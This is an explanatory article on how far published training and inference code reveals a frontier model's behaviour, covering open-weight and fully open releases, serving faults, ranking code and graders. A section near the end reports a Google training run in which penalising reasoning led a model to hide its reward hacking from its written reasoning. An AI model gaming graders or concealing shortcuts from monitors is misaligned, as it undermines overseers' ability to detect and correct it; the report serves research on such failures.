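# Releasing training and inference code as transparency for frontier AI models, and how far released code must match internal code

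## The code behind a frontier model and who publishes it

Companies and research groups that build large AI models sometimes publish code for training a model, running a finished one, or both. Several schemes that rate AI developers on transparency give credit for such releases. The practice comes from ordinary software, where the source code lets anyone see what a program does and build a working copy. It suits AI models poorly because their behaviour comes mostly from numbers computed during training, and only partly from code that people wrote. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because the companies behind the leading ones, including Anthropic and OpenAI, don't publish those numbers.

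### From raw data to a reply

Developers build a model with a series of programs. At each stage, they feed data and settings into a program, and its output goes into the next stage.

| Stage | Code | Configuration | Data going in | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering | Crawlers, filters, tokenizer | Choice of sources, filter thresholds | Web pages, books, images, audio | A training corpus |
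| Pretraining | Large-scale training program | Network size, learning rate, batch size, data mixture | The corpus | Weights of a base model |
| Fine-tuning | Training program for example conversations | Mix of examples, number of passes | Prompts with good answers | Weights that follow instructions |
| Reinforcement learning | Program that samples answers, scores them and updates the weights | Scoring rules, answers per prompt | Prompts, with checks or preferences | Final weights |
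| Serving | Inference code | System prompt, sampling settings, numerical precision | A user's message | A reply |

A trained model consists of an architecture (the layout of the network) and weights (the numbers learned in training). Training code produces the weights and covers everything from data processing to reinforcement learning. Inference code loads the weights and turns an input into an output. Configuration is the settings for a particular run, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the data mixture and the batch size (how much data goes into one update).

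Definitions of configuration vary. In May, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) published a glossary that counts configuration as part of training code, which they define as including "all arguments and settings". Separating the two is useful because a developer can publish a complete training program without its settings. Some research groups list them separately. For example, *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, comes with training code, the configuration of every run in the paper, and the order in which the training program read the data.

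Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family from October 2026, is a good example of the whole chain because its makers published nearly all of it. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, start from an earlier version, for which the team gathered 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) in more than 1,000 languages. Their filters removed personal information and dropped pages whose owners had opted out of crawling, even if they opted out after the crawl. In pretraining, the program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. For version 1.5, the team continued training from the old weights, using about 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 trillion for the 70-billion-parameter model.

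A model trained only to predict text continues documents rather than answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them (for example, by checking whether a sum is correct), and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The Apertus team also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and gave the smaller model a final round of training guided by a published charter of principles.

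Serving is the only stage users interact with directly. The inference code puts the user's message into a chat template, a fixed text format that marks who is speaking. It then runs the network to get a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

The main list of code for this work contains fourteen public repositories. They include a training program adapted from an existing one, a tokenizer that turns text, images and sound into tokens, and separate repositories for data preparation, post-training and evaluation. The training code of a current model is a collection of programs, and a developer can easily publish only some of them.

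### Why the source code does not contain the behaviour

Whether ordinary software is open depends mainly on whether its source code, the readable instructions that programmers write, is published. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a law paper by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, explains that customers of closed software get only a compiled file, which a computer can run but nobody can easily read.

A neural network splits the program in two. Write x for the input, w for the weights and y for the output. The inference code computes

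y = f(x; w).

People wrote f, and many models share nearly the same f. The weights come out of a separate computation,

w = T(D, c),

where T is the training code, D the data and c the configuration, with some random choices mixed in, such as the numbers the weights start from. Someone who has f and T still does not have w. To get it they would need D and c as well, and enough computers to run T.

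The Apertus release shows that inference code alone does not determine how a model replies. Xu and colleagues published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of the 8-billion-parameter model from after pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and each of the two later steps. The same inference program can load any of these checkpoints without changes to its code, but the replies differ from one checkpoint to the next.

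*Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* is a thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. One contributor wrote that they could rebuild the database program PostgreSQL from source at once if every compiled copy vanished. But if every copy of the weights of Meta's Llama model vanished, the contributor argued, no one could rebuild them without the data and the code.

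The comparison treats weights as a compiled file whose source is the data plus the training code. On another view, the weights and inference code are the program, and the data and training methods are tools used to make it, no more part of the source than a programmer's text editor. The disagreement matters a good deal for whether an open-weight model should be called "open source", but much less for code that a developer publishes without weights, because on either view the part that governs most of the model's behaviour is missing.

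A model's weights hold most, but not all, of the information about its behaviour, and some is in the serving code and its settings. Apertus 1.5, for example, has an optional "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Turning on this mode with a flag in the chat template raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points without changing the weights. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reported in July 2026 that changing the software around a model, which controls what the model can see, remember and do, can affect performance more than changing the model.

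### Closed-weight, open-weight and fully open models

A closed-weight developer offers a model, such as Claude or GPT, only through its own or its partners' services. Customers send text through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and get text back without receiving the weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, whatever else the developer publishes. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) gives Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as examples. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Running a downloaded model can require expensive hardware. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even at reduced numerical precision, which cost about $200,000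 in total, not including the servers.

Someone with that hardware can run the model and train it further. But they can't redo or inspect the earlier stages of training, as Marcus complains in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without its Reddit data cannot remove that data and retrain the model, and a scientist cannot check whether benchmark answers were in the training set.

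A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and its training data or the means to obtain it. Apertus is fully open, as is *Olmo 3*, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model from the chip maker AMD, with checkpoints from every major training stage, configurations, data mixtures and training code. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 added Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints saved throughout training, code and logs. Its reason was that researchers often get only the final weights and cannot see how a model developed. The European Open Source AI Index, which scores training code separately, lists Apertus, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 among the most open models.

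Some releases are hard to assign to one pattern. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron as truly open, while Lambert places it in between because Nvidia released much of the data but not all of it. According to *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, a commentary by the analyst firm RedMonk, DeepSeek published code for reinforcement learning and scripts for distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one), but not the full pipeline. Meta released fine-tuning scripts alongside Llama. The training code from both companies covers only late stages.

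More open models tend to be less capable. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. In a ranking of 1 September 2026 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight.

### How much training code is public

That ranking appears in Mozilla's recurring survey *The State of Open Source AI* (latest edition 1.1, September 2026). Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative asks for. In the survey, "open" means downloadable weights unless Mozilla says otherwise.

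The survey's results on code are harder to interpret. The ten criteria that Mozilla prints with its table come from the initiative's definition for ordinary software. They include source code but do not mention data, which the initiative requires in its separate Open Source AI Definition. Because criteria for ordinary software don't need to distinguish code that runs a model from code that trains one, a "yes" for source code could mean either. The zero for data also depends on which sixteen releases Mozilla chose. The survey's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code, which suggests that the consortium's model is not among the sixteen.

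Other counts cover training code directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models on it from 2025, 80 had unreleased training code, four had training code under an open-source licence, and the rest had restrictive terms or an unclear status. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. RedMonk's sample had 28 closed models and 40 with downloadable weights, and none of the 40 came with full training code. RedMonk left out Olmo and the older research suite Pythia as not competitive enough, so this finding applies to the commercial market rather than to all models.

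Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 model releases against 24 pretraining criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI companies disclose. All 14 fully open releases met the criterion for training code, and none of the 27 open-weight releases did. This split partly reflects how the releases were classified, since Islam and Zaman used access to code and data to sort them. A more informative result is that, across 24 pairs of consecutive releases, the later one scored lower in 11 cases and higher in six. Readers who take the documents for one version as a guide to the next will therefore often be wrong, and the same caution applies to code.

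The transparency index scored 13 companies in 2025, several of them closed-weight, and only one had released code that qualified. A developer that publishes its code but not its weights doesn't fit any of the G7 document's four tiers of AI openness, because every tier includes the weights.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 48 training runs of one type of network. The recipes and test results are public, but the weights are not, because only the weights of another type were cleared for release. Anyone who wants those 48 models has to train them again, and can try to do so because the recipes specify the reported runs. A company that published a frontier training program without its data or configuration would give outsiders less to work with. They would also have to trust the company's claim that the program resembled the one it uses.

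## Inference code and what it discloses

Developers who release weights usually release some inference code too, because weights are useless without a program that loads them. The published code is typically much simpler than the software behind a commercial service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who reads the published code can learn how the network is laid out, but may learn little about the service most people use.

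### How a model answers one request

The inference code first puts the user's message into the chat template, and the tokenizer then converts the result into a list of numbers, one for each token. Both the template and the tokenizer must match the ones the developer used in training. The code repository for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025, includes a warning that the models work correctly only with a template called harmony. According to the model card, their tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used in closed models such as GPT-4o.

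Next, the program runs the network in two phases, described in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026). In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in a single forward pass (one trip through every layer of the network). In decode, it makes one forward pass for each new token of the reply. During these passes, the layers compute two short lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. All later passes use them, so the program stores them in memory, in a key-value cache, instead of recomputing them.

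Each pass ends with a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The program converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the program takes the top one. Above zero, it draws a token at random, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. For Claude, this threshold is typically 0.99 or 0.999, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* from September 2025.

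All this arithmetic has limited precision. OpenAI stores most of the gpt-oss weights as four-bit numbers, and each block of numbers shares a scaling factor. This lets the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, run on one 80-gigabyte processor. Coarser rounding saves memory but shifts the tokens' scores slightly, which can change the highest-scoring token.

A server also has to answer many users at once, so it runs each forward pass over tokens from several requests. With continuous batching, new requests join between passes and finished ones leave, so nobody has to wait for the longest reply in the group. *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on emulating such servers, notes that the batch's shape and memory use therefore change at every step. Servers can also reuse a key-value cache when another request starts with the same text. This can save up to about 90% of the cost per token, according to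 *Tutti* (2026), a paper on keeping these caches on solid-state drives. Batching and caching are meant to save time and money without changing the answer, but rounding differences between batches are one reason identical requests can get different replies.

Much of this machinery depends on the architecture, and a working server needs much more than a definition of the network. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, uses a new component to select which earlier tokens the network should attend to. To support it, the team behind vLLM, an open-source serving engine, had to handle prefill and decode separately for that component and manage different cache layouts (vLLM, 2025).

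### What a commercial service adds

A serving engine sits between the API, which receives requests, and the low-level code that runs on the chips. A company that sells access to a model puts more software around the engine, and some of it affects the replies as much as the engine does.

Inference code can also add a system prompt, text that the company places before the user's message to set the model's identity, tone or rules. *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released* (ndurner, 2025) reports that the prompt template OpenAI published with gpt-oss contains the line "You are ChatGPT". The blogger had already noticed that o1 seemed to prefer that name to its own, so the published template gives a small hint about a closed OpenAI model.

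A router decides which machines handle a request. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and in 2025 it had separate groups of servers for short and very long conversations. Filters check messages and replies and can block them. Tools let the model act, for example by searching the web. The gpt-oss repository includes a browser tool and a tool that runs Python code. OpenAI notes that the Python tool used in training kept its state between calls, while the published one starts fresh each time.

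Published inference code usually includes the network's definition and dimensions, the tokenizer, a script that loads or converts the weights, and a simple loop that generates text. It usually leaves out the routers, filters and scheduling software that the developer runs in its own service.

### Three releases and their stated limits

The repositories for xAI's Grok-1, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3 all follow this pattern. All three models are mixtures of experts, meaning that each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks.

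| | Grok-1 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 314 billion | 117 billion and 21 billion | 671 billion |
| Developer's label | "Example code" | "Reference implementations for educational purposes" | "Simple and lightweight demo" |
| Main contents | Code that loads the weights and continues a test prompt | Three versions of the inference code, tools, a chat program, an example API server | Weight converters, chat and batch scripts |
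| Stated limits | Inefficient expert layer | Not expected to run in production | "Example only"; other engines recommended |

xAI chose a slow version of the expert layer on purpose, so that people could check the model's correctness without specially written GPU code. OpenAI likewise wrote its plainest version to show the exact architecture. That version needs at least four H100 processors, while a more optimised one runs on a single processor. OpenAI accepts bug fixes to the repository but doesn't intend to accept new features. DeepSeek gives commands for running its demo on two machines with eight processors each, then recommends SGLang, LMDeploy, TensorRT-LLM or vLLM, all of which other groups develop.

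The developers say openly that this code is for reading and trying out. It is good evidence about the architecture because anyone can load the weights into it and check whether it produces sensible text. If the published code had the wrong number of layers, for example, the weights would not fit.

That check can miss smaller errors. On 17 November 2025, seven weeks after releasing V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek announced that earlier versions of its demo code contained a mistake. Two modules needed token position information in different arrangements, and the code gave one of them the wrong one, which could make the model perform worse. The demo still ran, but a reader who treated its code as an exact description of the model would have copied the mistake.

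### How serving code changes a model's behaviour

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its serving infrastructure.

The first was a routing error that began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming long-context version. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much more common, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at only 0.18%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

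The second fault, a wrong setting on Google's chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third bug involved precision, sampling and batching. Anthropic's code calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, moved some operations to 32 bits. As a result, different parts of the program could rank different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the cause. This exposed another bug in a fast, approximate version of top-k. With some models and batch sizes, it could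 select entirely the wrong tokens, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic reports how many requests the routing fault affected but not how much worse the answers were, so the size of the overall effect is unclear. The account is still strong evidence that serving software affects the quality of answers, since a company has little reason to invent such faults. Reading code is a limited way to find them. Anthropic's engineers had all of the source code and still needed weeks to find the faults, partly because their usual evaluations missed the problem. An outsider with only the definition of the network could not have found any of the three.

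Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allows a more direct comparison because many companies serve it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and checks the tool calls, the structured messages a model outputs to use a tool. One measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format. In the results of 15 November 2025 for the September version of K2, Moonshot's own service scored 100%. Of the 14 other deployments, five also scored 100%, while six scored between 72% and 76%.

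A second measure tests whether a provider's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service. It combines precision (the share of the copy's calls that Moonshot's service also made) and recall (the share of Moonshot's calls that the copy also made) into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because sampling is random, Moonshot also ran its own service repeatedly, which scored 84% on average and 82.71% at its lowest. It set the acceptable level at 80%. Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%, well outside the normal variation. Groq's calls all had the correct format, but Groq often made them on different requests than Moonshot's service did.

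Moonshot competes with these providers, and its second measure scores similarity to its own service rather than quality. But it published the test program and half of the test set, so others can repeat much of the work. The results alone don't prove that inference code caused the gaps, since a provider may also have compressed the weights to save memory.

An engineer's investigation gives better evidence about the code. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer ran the September version of K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

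- For security reasons, vLLM passed only explicitly declared settings to the chat template. It therefore dropped the one that marks the start of the model's turn, and the model often just continued the user's text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's raw code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser, which reads tool calls out of the reply, threw away calls whose identifiers deviated slightly from the official format. Moonshot's service avoids most such deviations by rewriting old identifiers in the conversation before the model processes it.

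Moonshot corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 with no retraining. Most of the gap had come from a few lines of text formatting. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not available in the current request. In Moonshot's service, a component called the Enforcer prevents these errors by blocking the model from generating the names of unavailable tools. vLLM, though a good public engine, had no equivalent, so even someone running the official weights on it could not fully reproduce the official service.

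By April 2026, Moonshot AI had concluded that differences between its service and other providers' were widespread. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. The company now fixes the temperature at 1.0 and the top-p threshold at 0.95 in thinking mode on its own API. It also published a broader set of tests, including long mathematics problems that reveal caching bugs and damage from low precision that short tests can miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

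### Inference code without the weights

In all of these cases, somebody could run the model. A closed-weight developer that published only its inference code would give outsiders a program without its main input, the weights. The social network X did something very similar with the ranking system for its "For You" feed. X (2026) adapted the system's network code from the Grok-1 release, though the system isn't a chatbot.

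In January 2026, X published code that collects candidate posts, filters them, and uses a trained model to predict how a user will react to each one. The documentation lists 15 possible reactions, from liking a post to reporting it. The program combines the predictions into a score:

score = Σ_i a_i × P(reaction_i)

The numbers a_i are scoring factors that X sets by hand, positive for likes and negative for blocks. The code showed which posts the system removes before ranking, such as those from blocked accounts. It also showed that a post's score does not depend on which other posts the model evaluates alongside it. X released the code without the model's weights, the training data or the size of the scoring factors. As heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explained, readers could tell that a block lowers a post's score but not by how much.

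An earlier release, from 2023, was more informative on this point because it included the factors. A reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* used the factors to show that negative feedback carried a lot of weight, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts as uninteresting. The institute also warned that such numbers go out of date quickly, and the company had already changed them once since publishing the code.

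X's newer code reveals less than the earlier versions because a trained model has replaced written rules. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, argued that the earlier code contained preferences for posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, and that any such preference would now be in the trained model. Wiedemann did not demonstrate a bias in the new model, and the code alone would not be enough to demonstrate one.

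Readers can also overestimate what they have learned from released code. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun criticised popular posts that claimed to have found tricks in the code for going viral, because the release could not support such conclusions. Thickstun called the release "redacted" and said nobody could use it for a real audit.

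X later filled some of the gaps. In May it added a small trained model and a script that runs the ranking process from start to finish. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called the model a toy, almost certainly at least ten times smaller than the real one in every dimension, but found it good enough to check that parts of the code work as X describes. In August, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X published the scoring factors and more of its filters. The factors show how much weight the system gives a predicted block compared with a predicted like, which the January code did not show. Readers would still need the live model's predictions to find out which posts the system favours.

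The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose that xAI had published Grok-1's code and dimensions but kept the weights. The network has 64 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel units that produce keys and values) of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token would take

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A full context of 8,192 tokens would take about 2.1 gigabytes. An outsider could therefore estimate how many users one machine can serve, and could fill the network with random numbers to measure its speed. The replies would be gibberish, and the outsider would learn nothing about the model's knowledge, honesty or safety. If the developer also left out the dimensions, even the estimate of memory would be impossible.

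| What an outsider wants to know | Inference code with weights | Inference code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the network | Yes, and a test run can expose large errors | Yes, if the dimensions are included, but on trust |
| Written rules, such as templates and filters | Only those in the release | Only those in the release |
| Replies to a particular prompt | Yes, with the published setup | No |
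| Preferences learned in training | Through experiments | No |
| Whether the developer's service runs this code | No | No |

Anyone with an account can already test how a closed model behaves, so the main use of publishing inference code is to help explain that behaviour. The engineer who investigated Kimi K2 could trace failures to particular lines because the template and the engine were both public, while Claude's users had to wait for Anthropic to explain what had gone wrong. The most useful files for a closed-weight developer to publish would therefore be the chat template, system prompt, sampling settings, tool definitions and filtering rules, because these record people's decisions about behaviour. The network definition, which the three repositories document best, would explain much less about the model's replies.

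## Training code and what it discloses

Training code can show decisions that inference code does not, such as which web pages the developer discarded and which answers it rewarded. How much a reader learns depends on which training programs the developer publishes and whether it includes the settings and data.

### Data filters and mixtures

A data pipeline turns raw pages into a stream of tokens. It usually removes duplicates, identifies languages and scores each page for quality. A quality filter can be as simple as

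keep the page if q(page) > τ,

where q is a small trained model that rates pages and τ is a threshold. The code shows that the developer filters for quality and at what point. But the pages that survive depend on τ, which is a setting, and on q, which has weights of its own. If the developer trained q to prefer encyclopaedia articles, it would probably reject a lot of informal writing that a q trained on forum answers would keep.

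The pipeline then decides how much of each source to use. One common rule gives source i, which has n_i tokens, the share

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α.

Suppose a developer has 900 billion tokens of web text and 100 billion of computer code. Computer code makes up 10% of the training mixture when α = 1 and 25% when α = 0.5. The same line of the program produces both mixtures, so only the configuration shows which one the developer chose.

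Pipelines disclose more when they generate text as well as filter it. A program that asks an existing model to write training documents normally contains the instructions, in which the developer plainly describes what it wanted. Xing (2026) reports in *K2-Horizon* that such pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens for K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi. IFM's release covers all of these pipelines, which Xing calls the part of development that open releases disclose least often.

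The release also covers the pretraining data. The blogger jacobhaimes (2024), in *"Open Source AI" is a lie, but it doesn't have to be*, thought that nobody could store the full data for every model separately, since the largest text-only run had used an estimated 45,000 gigabytes. Four of the K2 Horizon models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which is about twice that size at roughly four bytes per token. Size alone therefore no longer explains why a developer withholds its data.

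### Architecture, loss and optimizer

The definition of the network is largely the same in training and inference code. Training adds a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted the text:

L = −(1/N) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t and N is the number of tokens. A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the network gave it 1%. Nearly every language model uses this formula, so publishing it discloses very little. Publishing any extra terms discloses more. For example, mixture-of-experts models are often trained with a term that discourages the network from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

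Training code also lets outsiders test claims about the architecture. IFM's new design, Mixture-of-Value Attention, uses experts inside the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. According to Xing, a model with this design and a new attention gate nearly matches a conventional 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, while using one-seventh as many parameters for each token. Anyone with the weights and inference code can compare the two finished models. With the training code, a research group could also train small networks with and without each component to find out whether each one helps.

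The optimizer is the rule that changes the weights after each batch. In its simplest form it is

w ← w − η_t g,

where g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η_t is the learning rate at step t. A schedule typically raises the learning rate at the start of training and lowers it later. The code contains the shape of this curve, but the numbers are often in a separate file. Without that file, a reader couldn't tell a peak of 0.0003 from one of 0.003, and the higher rate could make the whole run fail. A developer that followed the G7 definition of training code would have to publish that file too.

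### Distributed-training machinery

Frontier models are too large for one chip, so much of the training code divides the work among thousands of chips, saves checkpoints and recovers from failures. The startup Reflection AI trained Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, over two months on several thousand graphics cards. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company built a system that returns the run to an earlier point after certain data errors and continues from there. *Forge V2.0* (MiniMax, 2026) describes the Chinese company's system for training a model of 3 trillion parameters with reinforcement learning on 10,000 chips.

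A competitor could save a lot of engineering time by reading such code. Someone worried about how a model treats its users would learn much less from it, though small details in this layer sometimes affect the finished model.

One such detail is rounding. The 16-bit number format common in training keeps so few digits that the order of additions matters. In that format, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256, because each 1 disappears in rounding, while 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. IFM's training program, xLLM, split one calculation in the router of the 36-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model into two parts. The router picks the experts for each token. SGLang's *K2 Horizon*, a guide to serving these models, gives a setting that makes the serving engine split and round the calculation as xLLM did. Without it, two experts with nearly equal scores could swap places in the router's ranking. Someone with only the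 weights and a definition of the network would have no reason to look for this setting.

### Fine-tuning

Code for supervised fine-tuning is usually short because it reuses most of the pretraining program. It adds the chat template and a mask that sets which tokens count in the loss. Unless the mask excludes the user's messages, the model learns to imitate users as well as to write replies.

The example conversations used in fine-tuning affect a model's behavior far more than the code does. Suppose a developer uses the same code to fine-tune the same base model twice, once on 10,000 careful refusals and once on 10,000 answers that comply with every request. The two resulting models will behave very differently. A developer can therefore publish all of its fine-tuning code without disclosing what it taught the model.

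### Reinforcement-learning environments and graders

In reinforcement learning, the developer's choices are easier to find in the code. An environment gives the model a task and tools and decides when an attempt is over. A grader then scores the attempt. The following invented grader scores answers to factual questions:

```python
def grade(answer, correct, wrong_penalty):
    if answer == "I don't know":
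        return 0
    if answer == correct:
        return 1
    return -wrong_penalty
```

Write c for the penalty and p for the probability that the model's best guess is right. Guessing earns p − (1 − p)c on average, and admitting ignorance earns 0. So guessing pays whenever

p > c / (1 + c).

If c is 0, the model does best by always guessing, however little it knows. If c is 1, guessing improves its expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if c is 3, the threshold is 75%. Training on many questions with this grader would push the model towards guessing or caution, depending on c. The value of c is in the configuration, so someone who read only the code would know that the developer could discourage guessing but not whether it did.

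A careful reader could find other problems without seeing the configuration. The grader accepts only one wording, so a model that replies "I'm not sure" gets the same penalty as one that invents an answer. A correct answer of "4.0" also counts as wrong if the stored answer is "4". Over many rounds, the model would learn the accepted wording along with the facts.

Real graders are often harder to read than this one. Many developers use a second model as a judge, with written instructions on what makes a good answer. The grader's code may then be a single line that sends the answer to the judge, so a reader would need the instructions, and ideally the judge's weights, to know what the grader rewards. The reader would also need to know what share of the tasks each grader scores, since one that scores 1% may have little effect.

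Releases of reinforcement-learning code don't always go this far. According to ThakiCloud, a cloud company, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) published all of the reinforcement-learning infrastructure behind its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Z.ai also reported merging more than ten specialist models into the final one in about two days. Such infrastructure generates answers, collects scores and updates the weights. The tasks and graders are separate inputs, and without them a reader can learn how the training ran but not what the specialists learned to do.

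### The accidental penalty at Google

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that only works on the grader's tests. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

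According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common over the course of training, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise accurately reflects the increase in hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as frequent (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

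In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model talked about hacking roughly the same amount throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it compares only two runs. The run with the error was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show that Gemini 4 Argon itself learned to hide its shortcuts.

Could someone reading the code have found the mistake? The passage that Cheng quotes doesn't identify the faulty line or setting, but a mistake like this can be very small. In an invented program, the difference might be one word:

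```python
penalty = shortcut_score(reply.full_text)  # includes the reasoning
penalty = shortcut_score(reply.answer)     # leaves it out
```

A reader with the exact code who was looking for this problem could probably find the first line. The search would be harder if a setting decided which text the grader received, because the code would then contain both options. It would be harder still if the program removed the reasoning by looking for special markers and the training data used different ones, because every line of the grader could then look correct.

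The reader would also have to know that the line was a mistake, since another developer might penalise reasoning on purpose. Google's stated policy of not doing so gives outsiders something to compare the code with. A reader can check code against a statement as specific as "our graders never see the model's reasoning", but most code comes with no such claim.

Publishing the training code might not have exposed the fault. Google's engineers could read all of their code, and the run still went ahead with the penalty in the wrong place. This was also a small experiment, so even a developer that published the training code of every product would probably have left it out. Samples of the model's reasoning from different points in training would have been more useful to outsiders, because anyone could have seen the effect by counting the words about hacking, without knowing where the fault was.

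### What the fullest releases include

Ai2's Olmo models are the longest-running example of this kind of openness among current releases. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published the programs OLMo-core, for pretraining, and Open Instruct, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ai2 also released Olmicro, a set of five models, with code, logs, checkpoints, evaluation results and a set of shorter architecture experiments. The five models share an architecture and training recipe, so researchers can compare sizes directly. Researchers can also continue training from any checkpoint with a different recipe, which costs much less than starting from the beginning.

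Ai2 says outsiders have used its earlier releases to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. Ai2 has an interest in saying so, and some of this work probably did not rely mainly on code. Researchers need to search the training data to find copied text, for instance.

K2 Horizon is much larger, with models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The list of published code in Xing's report of 16 November is unusually complete. It covers all training, evaluation and infrastructure code, including xLLM and a reinforcement-learning system called RL360, as well as the data pipelines, logs and checkpoints from every stage.

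The release was less complete at launch. On 3 September, a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), listed data, code and intermediate checkpoints as part of the release. But the model card for the largest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, listed only the final checkpoint as released, with the rest to follow. On 4 September, *K2 Horizon* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, noted that the training data was still missing. The models already carried the label "fully open", so anyone who gives credit for a release should check what people can download.

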